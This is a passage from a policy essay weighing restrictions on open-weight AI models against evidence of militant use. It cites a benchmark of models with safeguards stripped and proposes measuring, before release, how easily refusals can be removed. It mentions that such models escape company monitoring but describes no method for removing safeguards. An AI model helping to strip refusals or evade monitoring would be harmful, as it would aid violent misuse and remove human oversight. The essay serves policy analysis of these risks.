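One argument for restricting open-weight models is that their release is irreversible. A company that discovers militants misusing its chatbot can change the model or close their accounts, but it can do neither with a file that people have already copied. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that sceptics' own reasoning supports concern, because they expect terrorists to choose tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. A model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is all of these, and no company can monitor its use. Some of Juelich's interviewees were also open to using mass-casualty weapons, where even a small chance of success would be serious.

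The best-documented insurgent use of AI does not support a ban on downloadable models. Juelich's interviewees described chatbots that companies ran and could have monitored. Restricting downloads would not have stopped this use, though better monitoring might have. Hundreds of thousands of models are already in circulation, and Tech Against Terrorism's test included models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. A restriction in one country would mainly shift users to another country's models.

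Restricting open models would also hurt weak states. These models let governments and institutions that will never build their own run capable systems cheaply, under their own laws and without sending data abroad. A health ministry could use one to translate advice into a border language. An aid group with a safe computer could process the lists that Sudanese volunteers will not upload. But open models also let an interior ministry search its critics' messages without any foreign company being able to object. Open weights weaken safeguards against governments as well as rebels, and governments usually have more computers and data.

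The evidence from these wars alone makes a weak case for a general restriction. The case would be stronger if militants began to rely on downloaded models, or if tests showed that the largest of these models, with their refusals removed, gave substantial help with weapons that could kill thousands. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that, before releasing a model, developers measure how easily others can remove its refusals. That would be a sensible condition for releasing the most capable models, because nobody can fix the problem afterwards.

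Tech Against Terrorism, whose benchmark provides much of the evidence against models stripped of their safeguards, does not want a ban either. It favors measures aimed at the sites that distribute models and at testing before release. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending legal duties to the firms that host models. Such duties could cut off a rebel group that needs someone else's computers to run a large model, but they would do little about a small model on a commander's laptop or a ministry that runs models on its own servers.
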